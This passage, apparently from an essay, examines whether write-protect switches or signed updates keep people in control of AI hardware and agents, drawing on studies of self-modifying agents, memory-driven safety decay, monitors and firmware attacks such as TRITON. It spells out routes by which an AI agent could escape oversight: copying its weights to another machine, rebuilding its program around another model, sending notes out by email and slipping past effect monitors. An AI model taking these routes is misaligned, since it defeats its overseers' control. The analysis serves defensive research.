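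Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) generalized the arrangement in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which inspects everything that enters and leaves. It could produce trustworthy reports on how the owner uses the chip, including how much computation went into training a model. It could also enforce rules, and the right to sign new rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

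The scheme could optionally force updates by having the guarantee processor block any chip that did not install new firmware regularly, for instance every three months. This would spread security fixes and new rules quickly, but it would also give whoever signs the updates lasting power over every chip, including the power to add rules that the owners never accepted.

David Dalrymple, one of the report's four authors, had foreseen this problem. His original version of the scheme had rules that limited future rules, so that no later update could, for example, make chips send information about their owners to a government. Petrie and colleagues consider such limits "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Someone would have to write the rules in a formal language, with exact definitions of a backdoor and of reporting to an authority. The language would have to be broad enough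 for unforeseen needs and simple enough for people to reason about. A bottom layer of firmware that no update could change would then have to enforce the limits, and its designers would have to get it right the first time. Even if all this worked, the people with the power to write the rules might choose not to bind themselves.

The difficulty extends beyond this proposal because a signature check establishes who approved an update but doesn't limit what that signer may approve. Any such limit must come from a layer the signer cannot change. Even if every update carries a valid signature, the chain of authority must again end in something no instruction can alter.

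A switch could supply part of that ending. It would prevent software from changing the bottom layer but still let a person correct it, which might make an early mistake less harmful. It would not help anyone define a backdoor. It would also suit only rules that protect the owner, since an owner with physical access to the chip could move the switch to escape rules imposed by others. The proposal therefore depends on an enclosure designed to resist tampering even by the owner.

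Petrie and colleagues think the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use the chips for verification without forcing updates. Owners might also accept rules for a fixed period that they could not cancel early. Without forced updates, an owner who distrusts a new release could decline it, just as they could by leaving a write-protect switch closed. The disadvantage is that the owner may also keep old firmware with known flaws.

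### Governable AI and the key in a person's hand

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, went further and proposed signatures as a defence against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. The AI acts on the world only by sending commands to a separate device, which runs a simple program called a rule enforcement module. The module checks each command against a list of rules and either passes it on or replaces it with a safer one. Their main example is a self-driving car. If the AI commands a sharper turn than the rules allow at that speed, the module substitutes the sharpest permitted turn.

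The AI could escape this control by changing the rules, so the module loads new rules only if they have a valid signature. The signer carries a USB key containing a chip that generated the private key and never releases it. To approve a change, the signer plugs the USB key into an offline terminal. The terminal computes the hash of the new rules, and the chip signs the hash. Someone then copies the rules and the signature to the device, and the module checks the signature and the version number before loading the rules. The design can also require signatures from any $M$ of $N$ authorised signers.

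Signed updates still require a person's physical act, but at the signing terminal rather than at the machine being updated. A single signing session can change the rules in a million cars, and each car can verify which rules the signer approved. A switch in every car would not show what was changed or who changed it. This is the strongest reply to the claim that only a switch leaves the final decision to a person.

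Wang and colleagues argue that intelligence is no help against good cryptography. They calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people had a 128-core processor, guessing a 256-bit key would take about $6 \times 10^{47}$ years on average. But they overstate the case by saying that guessing is the only way to break such a system. Common signature methods depend on mathematical problems such as factoring large numbers. Known methods for solving these problems are much faster than trying every key, and nobody has proved that even faster ones don't exist. Still, to break a well-chosen signature method, an AI would need to make a mathematical discovery that cryptographers have failed to make for decades, and a software flaw would be a much easier target.

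Their formal proof depends on the assumptions that the AI and the controlled system run on separate devices, that the AI cannot physically attack hardware, and that people can write rules good enough to prevent disaster. It also assumes that the checking device can protect itself, largely because the device verifies its own software when it starts. But that check, like the one on the example server's weights, does not detect later changes to the running copy.

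In the tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes across simple grid maps. Without the module, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 and 10% on 7 × 7. With the module rejecting illegal moves and making it plan again, the model succeeded every time. When the researchers altered the module or its rules, the operating system refused to load them. The results show that standard tools can enforce a signature requirement, but the tests did not include a capable adversary.

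The example server does not meet the first assumption as it stands, because its AI agent administers the same machine that would check the rules. The owner would have to move the checking to a second device that the agent does not administer. A write-protect switch on that device could protect the public key from a flaw in the device's software, though the key could just as well be stored in fuses.

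### When someone steals the signing key

In any signature scheme, anyone who has the private key can produce valid signatures, including a thief. Regenscheid observes that a thief could sign firmware that damages devices or carries malware, and concludes that any proper use of signatures needs a plan for recovering from a stolen key. One plan is to use a hierarchy of keys, as Chrome OS does. Another is to let updates replace the stored public keys.

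Under the second plan, a list of keys that updates can change helps the maker recover if a private key is stolen, but attackers could tamper with it. A permanent key resists tampering, but the device then needs another way to stay secure if the matching private key leaks. An insider is as dangerous as a thief because, as Petrie points out, an attacker might persuade an employee of the chip maker to add a backdoor or produce a modified version, and the result would look genuine.

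Petrie's remedy for a leaked regulator's key is to require several signers, for example two-thirds of an approved group. Suppose that three people hold keys and that each key has an assumed 1% chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least two keys is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The improvement depends almost entirely on independence. Three keys in the same office, used on the same computer, are barely safer than one.

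The benefit of a switch depends on how much of the chip it covers. If it protects only the root key, as in Chrome OS, a thief with an ordinary signing key can still install malicious firmware remotely. But the thief cannot replace the root key, so the root key's holder can retire the stolen key. If the thief has the private root key, no remote remedy is reliable, and somebody has to visit the machine and install a new root key by hand. Without a switch or another physical route, the machine may then be unrecoverable. If it uses a changeable list of keys, the thief can approve a list that leaves the owner out, and if the key is in fuses, the owner needs a spare fuse or a new part.

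If the switch covers all the firmware, a remote thief with a stolen signing key can't change the firmware unless someone at the machine opens the switch. This is the clearest advantage of a switch over signatures, but it means every legitimate update also requires a visit to the machine.

### When the signed update is harmful

A valid signature is evidence that the maker approved the firmware, but an honest maker can still sign firmware that contains a serious mistake. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security*, a report on NIST's catalogue of security controls, points out that every update carries risks, even one meant to close a vulnerability.

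The counter can make a bad release worse. If version 8 turns out to be faulty after the server has raised its counter, the server will reject version 7, even though that version worked, and the machines will stay broken until the maker fixes the fault and signs a version 9. Conversely, as Petrie notes, a chip whose owner never installs the corrected release never raises its counter, so an attacker can go on using the flawed version indefinitely.

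A switch helps with the first of these problems. Regenscheid gives rollback as an example of an operation that might require physical presence. An administrator at the machine could then return to version 7 after a bad release, but an intruder on the network could not use the same method to restore an old vulnerability.

The switch is much less useful for deciding whether to accept version 8. The engineer who opens it sees a signed file of several million bytes and has no practical way to judge it. If the maker recommends the update, the engineer will almost certainly install it. A second signer has the same weakness unless they examine the source code and build the file independently.

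Having to visit each server to flip its switch delays an update, which has some value. A company that updates 1,000 servers by hand over several weeks may discover a fault in the update after the first 20. It could get the same benefit without a switch by releasing the update in stages, provided that nobody with the signing key or the administrator's credentials skips them. And when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the delay leaves the remaining servers exposed.

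### When the counter goes backwards

A signature never expires by itself, so protection against rollback depends entirely on the counter. The counter must survive power loss, and nobody should be able to lower it. One-time fuses meet both conditions, but each fuse can record only one step. Petrie estimated that an AI chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With 100 bits, a chip that had to last five years could use a new licence only about every 18 days, so the licences would have to be larger than the sample.

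Petrie also described a design without a stored counter. The chip creates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs that request. An old approval fails because it contains the wrong number. But the chip needs a reply from the regulator each time it starts, so it loses much of the independence that offline licences were supposed to provide.

A third option is the replay-protected monotonic counter, a counter inside the flash chip that should only ever increase and that responds only to commands from a component with the right key. In *Hello Again*, a paper for a November 2026 computer security conference, Werling, Prein and colleagues published the first practical security analysis of these counters in PCs. They tested flash chips from Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice, along with the AMD and Intel controllers that use them, and assumed an attacker with physical access.

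They found two serious flaws. Winbond's chips could leak the key that authenticates commands, which let an attacker forge counter values. AMD's controllers did not verify that the counter had increased, so an attacker could secretly stop it from advancing. Two AMD machines without such counters accepted old flash contents. All the Intel controllers they tested, and the AMD controllers with counters, rejected a simple restoration of old contents.

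The flaws let an attacker restore an earlier state of the machine's security chip function, including its record of wrong PIN guesses. A four-digit Windows PIN then took at most 40 hours to find, compared with 69 days under the normal limits on guessing. According to Werling and colleagues, none of the companies they informed committed to fixing the underlying flaws, though Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

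The study did not demonstrate a firmware rollback and found no product that uses these counters to prevent one. The result matters for signed updates because a version number kept in the same kind of storage would have the same weakness. An attacker could restore an older number and then install an older release, whose signature would still be valid.

A switch cannot simply lock the counter, because the machine has to raise the counter after each update. The owner could instead write the minimum version into the read-only region, but then someone would have to visit the machine to raise it. A switch over the whole chip makes the counter less important, since no program can install any version while the switch is closed. Neither arrangement helps much against the attacker in the study, because someone who has the machine open and can reach the flash chip can usually reach the switch as well.

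## The case that a switch guards the wrong thing

Write-protect switches and signed updates control which files a machine accepts, but not what a program does with the data it reads after start-up. An AI agent reads a great deal of data, so its behaviour can change while every protected byte stays the same.

Fixed code that reads writable data can behave as if someone had rewritten the code. Write protection also does not prevent reading, so a program can copy the protected code, alter the copy and run it elsewhere.

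### A fixed program whose behaviour changes

Suppose the example server's flash chip holds a small interpreter, a program that reads commands from a file and carries them out. The interpreter reads the line whose number is in a counter, does what the line says, moves the counter to the next line and repeats. The switch protects the interpreter, but the file is on the disk. It tells the server how to handle invoices:

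1. If the amount is over $100, go to line 4.
2. Pay the invoice.
3. Stop.
4. Ask a person.
5. Stop.

A $500 invoice sends the interpreter from line 1 to line 4, where a person decides whether to pay it. If somebody changes line 4 to "Pay the invoice", the server pays the $500 without a person's approval. The interpreter's hash is unchanged, and it still passes every start-up check. If one of the interpreter's commands can replace a line of the file, the file can contain an instruction to rewrite line 4, so the change doesn't require an outsider.

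Call the interpreter $U$, the file $d$ and the incoming invoice $x$. The server's behaviour is $U(d, x)$, and the switch fixes only $U$. An interpreter with enough memory and a rich enough set of commands is universal, which means that for every program $p$ there is some file $d_p$ such that

$$U(d_p, x) = p(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Protecting a universal interpreter therefore doesn't limit which program the server effectively runs. A more restricted interpreter does. If its only commands are to compare, jump, pay, ask and stop, no file can make it erase a disk. But interpreters can sometimes do more than their designers intended. Attackers have built a small working computer out of an image format's decompression steps, which made software for displaying pictures carry out their instructions.

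A language model with fixed weights can also serve as $U$. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that stores pieces of text under names. A loop of about a dozen lines of code fetches the next prompt from memory, inserts any stored values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The loop then stores the new values it finds in the model's answer, including the next prompt.

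Schuurmans used 15 stored prompts, without changing the model's weights, to reproduce a universal Turing machine, a minimal mathematical computer that can run any program if it has enough memory. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so Schuurmans had to check the model's answers in at most 30 cases.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out a weakness in this result, its reliance on separate parsing programs to manage the exchange between the model and the memory. The prompts were also carefully designed, and nobody would run a useful agent this way. The construction shows that freezing the weights does not limit which procedures a system with writable memory can carry out. It gives no reason to expect that an agent's ordinary notes will make it behave badly, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they do.

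### Harmless memories, weaker refusals

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using seven language models whose weights they did not change. The agents first did harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, and stored short lessons from them. For each new task, the agent's program retrieved the three most relevant lessons and added them to the prompt. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out.

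Every model became less safe on all three sets of tests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

Longer prompts can impair a model whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of equal length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks with no lessons, 51% with lessons and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the lessons caused most of the change. In the cases the researchers examined where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the lesson had usually supplied a workable procedure. The lessons described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to refuse them.

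Memories of refusing harmful tasks limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Another language model scored the safety tests, and newer models may be less affected. Still, the pattern was consistent across models from four developers, and it occurred without an intruder. A start-up check would have approved the weights and the program, because both were as their makers intended.

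An inspection can also miss such changes if it happens too early. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety stayed steady and then collapsed at round 60, so an owner who tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

### Why restoring a file may not restore the agent

An owner who notices a change in the agent will probably look first at its written self-description, which Tallam compares to a constitution. The agent's program may load this file into every session, so an edit can change the agent's behaviour at once. If the agent can edit the file, it helps choose the rules under which it will later act.

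The edit also affects what the agent stores in memory, and those memories remain when the owner restores the old text. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. In the experiment described earlier, most of the edit's effect survived the restoration. A second model also scored how well the agent's answers matched its self-description at the time, giving 7.0 for the original agent and 3.6 after Tallam restored the text. Anyone who read the restored file would have misunderstood how the agent behaved.

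Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up cannot show that memory carried the old behaviour forward. It measured how far the answers of two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, moved in meaning from the originals. After Tallam restored the text, the answers were still about 80% as far from the originals as before. But the memory was a fixed list of 50 general technical questions and answers, and adding any such list to a prompt might shift the answers. Tallam did not run a comparison that both restored the text and cleared the memory. The length-matched comparison by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence that the content of memory matters, though for a different kind of behaviour.

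The owner can reverse the drift by restoring the original weights and text and clearing the memory at the same time, because the model then receives exactly the input it received at the start. However, this also erases everything useful the agent has learned.

Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each layer of an agent is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1 - r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects behaviour, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change, and $o$ how easily they can observe one. All four range from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02, the original training 0.07, the later safety training 0.08, memory 0.61, and weights that change during use 0.90.

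These values are guesses, but they make it easier to see where a switch helps. If the chain from the protected key extends to the weights, a start-up check can catch unauthorised changes to them, which addresses the highest score. The check also covers the two training layers, which seldom change anyway, but not memory, where changes are constant and hard to reverse.

### Ouroboros, an agent that rewrites its own program

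*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose work includes editing the source code of its own harness, also called Ouroboros. A harness is the program around a language model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. Each accepted edit becomes part of the program that handles later tasks.

One instance, named Hope, has run since February 2026 and talks to people by voice, email and several chat services. In its first 161 days it dealt with about 3,600 people and accumulated 1,085 changes to its own code, nearly seven a day. Some were ordinary repairs. For example, when people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates.

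The agent may rewrite its code, prompts, tools and the profile that describes its identity. It may not delete the core of its constitution, a list of principles that the harness loads for every task. Other rules protect the files that govern how it changes itself. A separate launcher starts and supervises the agent, and it receives an operator's stop command before the agent can process it. The spending limit is also outside the agent's control.

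The harness computes a fingerprint of each proposed code edit before a panel of language models reviews the edit, then computes the fingerprint again to check whether the edit changed during the review. Hope's recent reviews blocked 63.5% of attempts.

All of these protections are software. In the most permissive of three modes, the agent can edit protected files if the reviewers agree, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have the same blind spots as the agent. The researchers report no episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown. This result is encouraging, but it comes mainly from one long-running deployment and does not show what would happen if the agent exploited a flaw in the operating system beneath the supervisor.

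A write-protect switch could help with that flaw. The launcher, the core principles and the review code have approved versions that should rarely change, so a machine could check them at start-up from a protected key. But the rest of the harness changes about seven times a day, and if each change required someone to move a switch, self-development would become ordinary maintenance.

Ouroboros can also choose which outside model it uses. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that a different model may refuse fewer requests, cost far more or be easier to manipulate, even though the agent looks the same to its users. Because the weights of such a model are on another company's computers, a check on the weights stored on the agent's own machine would not detect the change.

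### Copies on other machines

An agent on the example server could get around protected weights in a similar way. If it can read the 140 GB file, it can send a complete copy to another machine in about 19 minutes, assuming a 1 Gbit/s network connection. Whoever controls that machine can alter the copy without a signature. The original server will still pass its checks because nothing on it has changed.

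The agent might not need its own weights. A sufficiently capable agent could write a new program that serves the same purpose as its original code and connect it to a different model. Protecting the original code would not prevent this, since the new program would not be a modified version of it.

For both routes, the agent needs somewhere to run the copy, credentials or money to use that place, and a connection that allows the transfer. A server's owner can restrict all of these, but a write-protect switch restricts none of them.

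### What the switch covers on the example server

The table applies to a system in which the switch protects the 4 MiB read-only region and the start-up checks extend to the weights. "Exposes at restart" means a check fails if the change lacks a valid signature, so a harmful change with a valid signature would pass.

| Part | Effect of the switch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Root key and first start-up code | Blocks the change | The flash chip ignores the write |
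| Updatable firmware | Exposes it at restart | The protected code checks the signature and version |
| Operating system kernel | Exposes it at restart | The firmware checks the signature |
| Weights on the disk | Exposes it at restart | Their hashes no longer match the signed list |
| Permission file | Exposes it at restart if the signed list includes it, otherwise neither | The owner must approve a fixed version |
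| Instruction file | Exposes it at restart if the signed list includes it, otherwise neither | A file that users or the agent can edit has no fixed version |
| Memory store | Neither | Its contents have to change during normal use |
| Running program and weights in working memory | Neither | A restart replaces them with the stored copies |
| Firmware in network cards and graphics processors | Neither | These parts have storage of their own |
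| Model on another machine | Neither | The server's checks do not reach it |

The division depends mostly on whether someone can approve the exact contents in advance. That is possible for weights that should stay the same for months, but not for memory, because a useful new memory changes the hash just as a harmful one does.

The switch could protect the permission file along with the weights. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a restricted environment that blocks network connections by default, fixes the rules for file access when it starts, and checks the agent's configuration against a hash. According to NVIDIA, even an agent that has received malicious instructions cannot loosen these rules. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the restrictions are enforced in software, but they show that an agent's memory can change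 while its permissions stay fixed.

### Removing the writable parts

One reply is that the argument depends on writable storage, which a designer can remove. Some small devices run a single program from read-only memory, have no command line or user accounts, and accept only short messages in a fixed format. They are much harder to change than the example server, because an intruder has nowhere to put new code and no way to start it.

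Preventing new code from running is not enough if the approved code is an interpreter. CASU, the microcontroller design described earlier, resets the processor if it tries to execute instructions outside the approved region. The invoice interpreter would never trigger that reset, because its instructions stay in the approved region and the altered invoice file is only data that it reads. Likewise, a processor running a language model executes the same approved program whatever the prompt contains. The designer therefore has to remove lasting memory as well as routes for new code.

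The reply is strong when both are removed. Schuurmans notes that a deterministic model with limited input length and no outside memory is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a model cannot run every program, and it always gives the same answer to the same input. A malicious document could still mislead it during one task, but the effect would end with that task.

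A translation service or a system that sorts incoming documents into categories could work this way, but an agent that manages a project for several months could not, because it has to remember what it did last week.

### Letting competence grow while authority stays fixed

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite assumption, that a robot's weights, memories and skills will change while it is in use, because owners want it to improve. They separate the robot's competence, which may grow without limit, from its authority, which may widen only when the operator signs a change.

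A document, the boundary contract, lists what the robot is for, what it must not do, which bodies it may use, who may update it and how others can audit it. If $C$ is the contract and $H$ a hash function, the robot's public identity is

$$D = H(C)$$

Moving to a new body or model supplier changes both $C$ and $D$ and requires a signature, while learning a better way to hold a cup changes neither. The rule also covers the problem in Ouroboros, where an agent chooses its own model, because a new supplier counts as a change of authority.

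A monitor outside the model enforces the contract. It works out the effects $E(a)$ of each proposed action $a$, such as what the action would read, write or spend, and compares them with the permitted effects $B(C)$:

$$\text{allow } a \quad \text{only if} \quad E(a) \subseteq B(C)$$

Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grip lower on a glass shelf because the shelf bends. That memory makes the robot more competent. But if the robot generalises the lesson into a rule that it may exceed its grip limits when uncertain, the memory would in effect give it authority that no operator granted. With the monitor in place, the rule can stay in the robot's memory without raising the limit.

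The hard part is working out an action's effects. The researchers tested four kinds of monitor against 32 disguised attacks. The monitor that checked only the names of actions allowed 75% of the attacks. One that searched for forbidden text allowed 50%, and one that checked file paths in advance allowed 25%. The monitor that traced what each action actually touched allowed none.

The last result is promising but easy to overstate. The researchers built the tracing monitor after some of the attacks had defeated earlier monitors, so they knew what it had to stop. Even if the 32 attacks had been a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Real attackers also choose their methods after studying the defence.

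Qin and colleagues say their guarantee depends on a monitor that identifies effects correctly. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can do this for every possible program, so they give the agent a restricted set of actions whose effects the monitor can trace. They have not yet tested one robot through the whole process of learning, updating and changing bodies.

They also tested whether training could replace the monitor. Small models that learned a specific prohibition became more cautious in general and blocked permitted actions as well as forbidden ones. In one test of behaviour from outside, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave the same answers to all 24 questions, so the test could not have revealed that a supplier had replaced one with the other.

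A write-protect switch fits this design well, though Qin and colleagues rely on signatures instead. The contract, the operator's public key and the monitor's code change rarely and have approved versions. The switch could protect the key, and start-up checks could cover the contract and the code. Like the rule enforcement module described earlier, the monitor should run on a device that the agent does not administer.

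### An agent that needs memory and a network

An agent that must remember its work and use the internet needs writable storage. The owner could clear its memory at intervals, but this may help only briefly. When Zhao and colleagues let agents add lessons continuously, the rate of harmful actions rose sharply early on and stayed high. After each reset, the agent would start collecting lessons again, and the owner would lose useful memories each time for only a short period of the original behaviour.

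Separating competence from authority is more reliable because nobody has to judge the memory store. If a monitor caps payments at $100, the cap applies whatever the agent has learned. Similar limits can make the model hard to copy. If the owner limits outgoing data to 1 GB a day and the monitor sees all the traffic, an agent would need 140 days to send out its weights.

Network limits are much less effective for text. An agent's notes and instructions may be only a few kilobytes, so a single email could carry them out for another model to use. If the agent is allowed to send requests to outside services, one of those services may be a language model that does part of the agent's reasoning. The owner can restrict the agent to approved addresses, but each restriction makes the network connection less useful.

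The monitor also cannot prevent harm done using only permitted actions. An agent with permission to send email can send a misleading message as well as a useful one. A payment cap can block a fraudulent $500 invoice but allow one for $90. Whether the agent pays the smaller invoice depends on its weights, instructions and memories, and the switch can keep only the weights and instructions at an approved version.

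## Is the switch really out of software's reach?

Even that limited protection holds only if no program can write to the protected region while the switch is closed. Whether a program can do so depends on the parts between the switch and the stored data, and software may control some of them.

### The tab on an SD card

The lock tab on an SD card is a simple example of a firmware-read switch. A switch in the socket signals the tab's position to the host, the device that holds the card. In its product manual, SanDisk makes the host responsible for protecting the card, because the tab's position is "unknown to the internal circuitry of the card". In a data sheet for its own cards, Kingston also requires the host not to write to or format the card when the tab is at "Lock".

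In practice, a few lines of code carry out this duty. Microchip's *SDHCx_IsWriteProtected Function* documents a routine that reads the switch in the socket and returns "true" if the card is protected. Blocking the write is left to the program that calls the routine, and a program that never calls it can write to a locked card. Some hosts do not check at all. In a note on a change to Linux, the developer Balletbo i Serra wrote that a host supporting write protection should refuse to write to a locked card, but described this as an optional feature of the SD specification.

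If the example server had a switch of this kind, an AI agent with administrator rights could alter the program that reads it, or bypass that program and send write commands directly to the flash chip. The switch would still prevent accidental writes, but it would not give a person the final decision, because software could override its setting.

### TRITON and the key left in PROGRAM

A physical key on an industrial controller played a central part in a serious attack in 2017. SecurityWeek reported that malware known to researchers as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan caused a shutdown at a critical infrastructure organisation in the Middle East. It attacked Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon safety controllers, small computers that monitor an industrial process and shut it down if conditions become dangerous.

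Each controller had a key switch with positions that included PROGRAM, RUN and REMOTE. According to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, nobody can program the controller unless the key is at PROGRAM. The key mattered because the network protocol for programming the controller required no authentication. The owner could restrict which network addresses had access, but an intruder who controlled the normal programming workstation already had an approved address.

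The key was at PROGRAM during the attack. The industrial security company Dragos concluded that the attack would have failed with the key at RUN, and two US government reports support this. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* lists the PROGRAM position as a requirement for delivering the malware. CISA's updated analysis, *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), describes how the installer checked the key's position before loading anything.

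According to CISA, once the malicious code was in place, it could read and change the controller's memory and run further code in any key position, including RUN. It accepted commands from any device on the safety network. The 2017 analysis had warned that the malware might contain bugs that stopped it from working properly, but later tests with a corrected version confirmed that an attacker could run arbitrary code on a controller.

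Chemical Facility Security News (2018) described the malware as bypassing the manual switch. That is accurate for the commands the malware accepted after installation, but installing it required the key to be at PROGRAM. If an engineer had turned the key to RUN an hour later, the malicious code would have kept working, and anyone inspecting the key would have seen it in the safe position.

The key controlled whether the controller accepted a new program, but it did not stop the processor from writing to its own memory. A flaw in the controller's software let the malicious program gain the firmware's privileges and alter the running copy of the firmware. The altered firmware could then change memory with the key at RUN, so the key's position evidently did not block those changes electrically. The key therefore protected the controller only as well as a switch read by firmware, which works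 only while the original firmware is running.

ICS-CERT notes that the stored firmware was in programmable read-only memory, which software could not rewrite, so the malware changed only the copy in working memory. A full reset would have removed those changes. The controller also had a check that would have halted it if the running firmware differed from the stored image, but the check was software in working memory, and the malware disabled it. The running copy on the example server is equally vulnerable.

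Later Triconex devices can require a digital signature on new programs. CISA considered this a stop-gap at best, because the signing certificates were on the programming workstation, where an intruder could use them. The same intruder could not have installed the TRITON malware with the key switch set to RUN. TRITON is therefore good evidence that a physical switch is safer than signing credentials kept on a networked computer. It is weaker evidence that a switch is safer than signatures when the maker keeps the private key offline, since an intruder who controlled the workstation would not have that key.

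ICS-CERT recommended moving the key to PROGRAM only when necessary, but acknowledged that few plants could leave it at RUN permanently. Industrial processes change, and their safety controllers may need frequent reprogramming. Even with good discipline, the key will sometimes be in a position that permits changes, and an intruder already on the network can wait for that.

### Settings behind the write-protect pin

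The switch on the example server is stronger than the Tricon key because the flash chip itself blocks the write from any sender, including the main processor and the server's management controller. But the switch protects nothing until software sets the protection bits and the range, as Purism's first laptop switches showed.

Status reports can hide this gap. Chromium lists several flags for the small processors in a Chromebook, such as the embedded controller. One flag, "ro_at_boot", means that the processor should protect its read-only firmware at the next start. If the processor resets while hardware protection is off, it leaves the firmware unprotected, but "ro_at_boot" stays set. An auditor who read only that flag would wrongly conclude that the firmware was protected. Three other flags show whether the hardware line is active, whether protection is currently on, and whether any memory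 that should be protected is not.

The embedded controller also shows that the two kinds of switch are not always clearly distinct. Its start-up code must turn on protection before it hands control to the updatable firmware. The protection therefore depends on software, as with an SD card, but that software is stored in the read-only region. Programs that arrive later cannot rewrite it while the protection is on. This is much safer than relying on an ordinary application to apply the protection, although a bug in the start-up code could still leave the region writable.

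Many flash chips can transfer data over four wires for speed, and in that mode the write-protect pin commonly becomes one of the data wires and stops working as a lock. If the server's maker has configured the chip this way, a switch connected to the pin protects nothing, and grounding the pin may disrupt the data. If the chip starts in a slower mode with its settings locked, software may be unable to turn on the faster mode. Whether the switch works therefore depends on the chip model and its settings, so knowing that a board has a write-protect pin is not enough.

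### A security chip in place of the screw

On newer Chromebooks, a security chip called Cr50 drives the write-protect line, and this chip runs its own firmware. Its command console has commands that turn write protection on, turn it off, or make it depend on whether the battery is connected, so that disconnecting the battery turns protection off.

According to Chromium, a person must complete an unlocking procedure with a special debugging board or cable, so malware on the laptop cannot simply issue the first command. The flash chip still blocks writes electrically while the line is active. But a program now sets the line's level, so the claim that no software can release the protection depends on Cr50's firmware working correctly.

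One line from Cr50 protects the main flash chip, the embedded controller's flash, a small configuration memory and the fingerprint processor, so releasing that line removes protection from all four. With separate switches, an engineer could unlock the embedded controller for repair while leaving the main firmware protected.

The fingerprint processor also uses the line to control test functions. Its developers left these functions in the firmware so that they could run automated tests on exactly the version customers receive. The functions run only if the hardware line is off or the read-only firmware is unprotected. Hardware enforces the signal for a flash chip, but firmware reads the same signal for the test functions. Someone who turns the line off to install new firmware may also enable test functions unrelated to the update.

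A security chip has advantages over a screw because it can require a deliberate procedure and can control several memories without a separate switch for each. But it adds a layer to the chain of authority, so the owner needs to know who can update the chip's firmware and whether an update can change the conditions for releasing the write-protect line. If the maker can change those conditions remotely, the maker's signing key is the root of authority, even though the owner still needs a cable to unlock the machine.

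### A fuse with a missing write lock

Fuses can also end the chain, and they have no line to release. But software may still be able to change a fuse in its original state, so a permanent key is secure only if something blocks further writes to the fuses that hold it.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found such a gap in EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors. These processors contain a separate security processor and a secret number, the root seed, stored in fuses. AMD had protected the important fuses against reading but had not correctly protected them against writing. The researchers could not read the seed, but their ability to write to fuses gave them two indirect ways to obtain it using only software.

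The seed was supposed to let a customer verify remotely that a server was running up-to-date firmware. In simplified form, the processor derives a chain of values from the seed $S$ with a one-way hash function $H$:

$$T_{255} = S, \qquad T_{v-1} = H(T_v)$$

Firmware with security version $v$ receives a key derived from $T_v$ and uses it to sign reports about the machine. An intruder who breaks version 5 can compute $T_4$ and $T_3$ by hashing $T_5$, but cannot compute $T_6$. This protects against rollback, since old firmware cannot produce a newer version's signature. But anyone who has $S$ can compute every value in the chain, so the researchers could forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one that was not installed.

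The attack required a machine that would still run old firmware with a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. Shen and Qin tested one processor model, the EPYC 7413, and claimed the result only for the Milan generation. AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack, which made the security processor run the researchers' code, and published a notice about it in May 2026. The study shows that a lock on one operation is no evidence of a lock on another, even when both protect the same secret, but it does not show that fuses in general are unreliable.

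In this attack, the researchers installed firmware on the motherboard's flash chip through its management controller, which an intruder could do remotely. A write-protect switch would block that step if it covered the whole chip and was turned on. It would help little against a dishonest cloud company, the kind of adversary these processors are meant to resist, because the company's staff could turn it off.

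### What write blockers let through

The flash chip on the example server cannot hold the model's weights, so its write-protect pin cannot protect them directly. An owner who wants a physical barrier could put the 140 GB weights file on a separate drive behind a write blocker, a device that passes read commands from a computer to a drive and stops commands that would change anything. Investigators use write blockers when they copy evidence, because starting a computer can alter an attached drive. In one experiment from *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), a paper from NIST's forensic testing project, Windows XP issued 967 write commands during start-up.

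A hardware write blocker is a small computer with its own firmware. It examines each command from the host, then forwards, replaces, answers or blocks it. The server's software cannot simply switch this off, but the protection is only as good as the blocker's rules.

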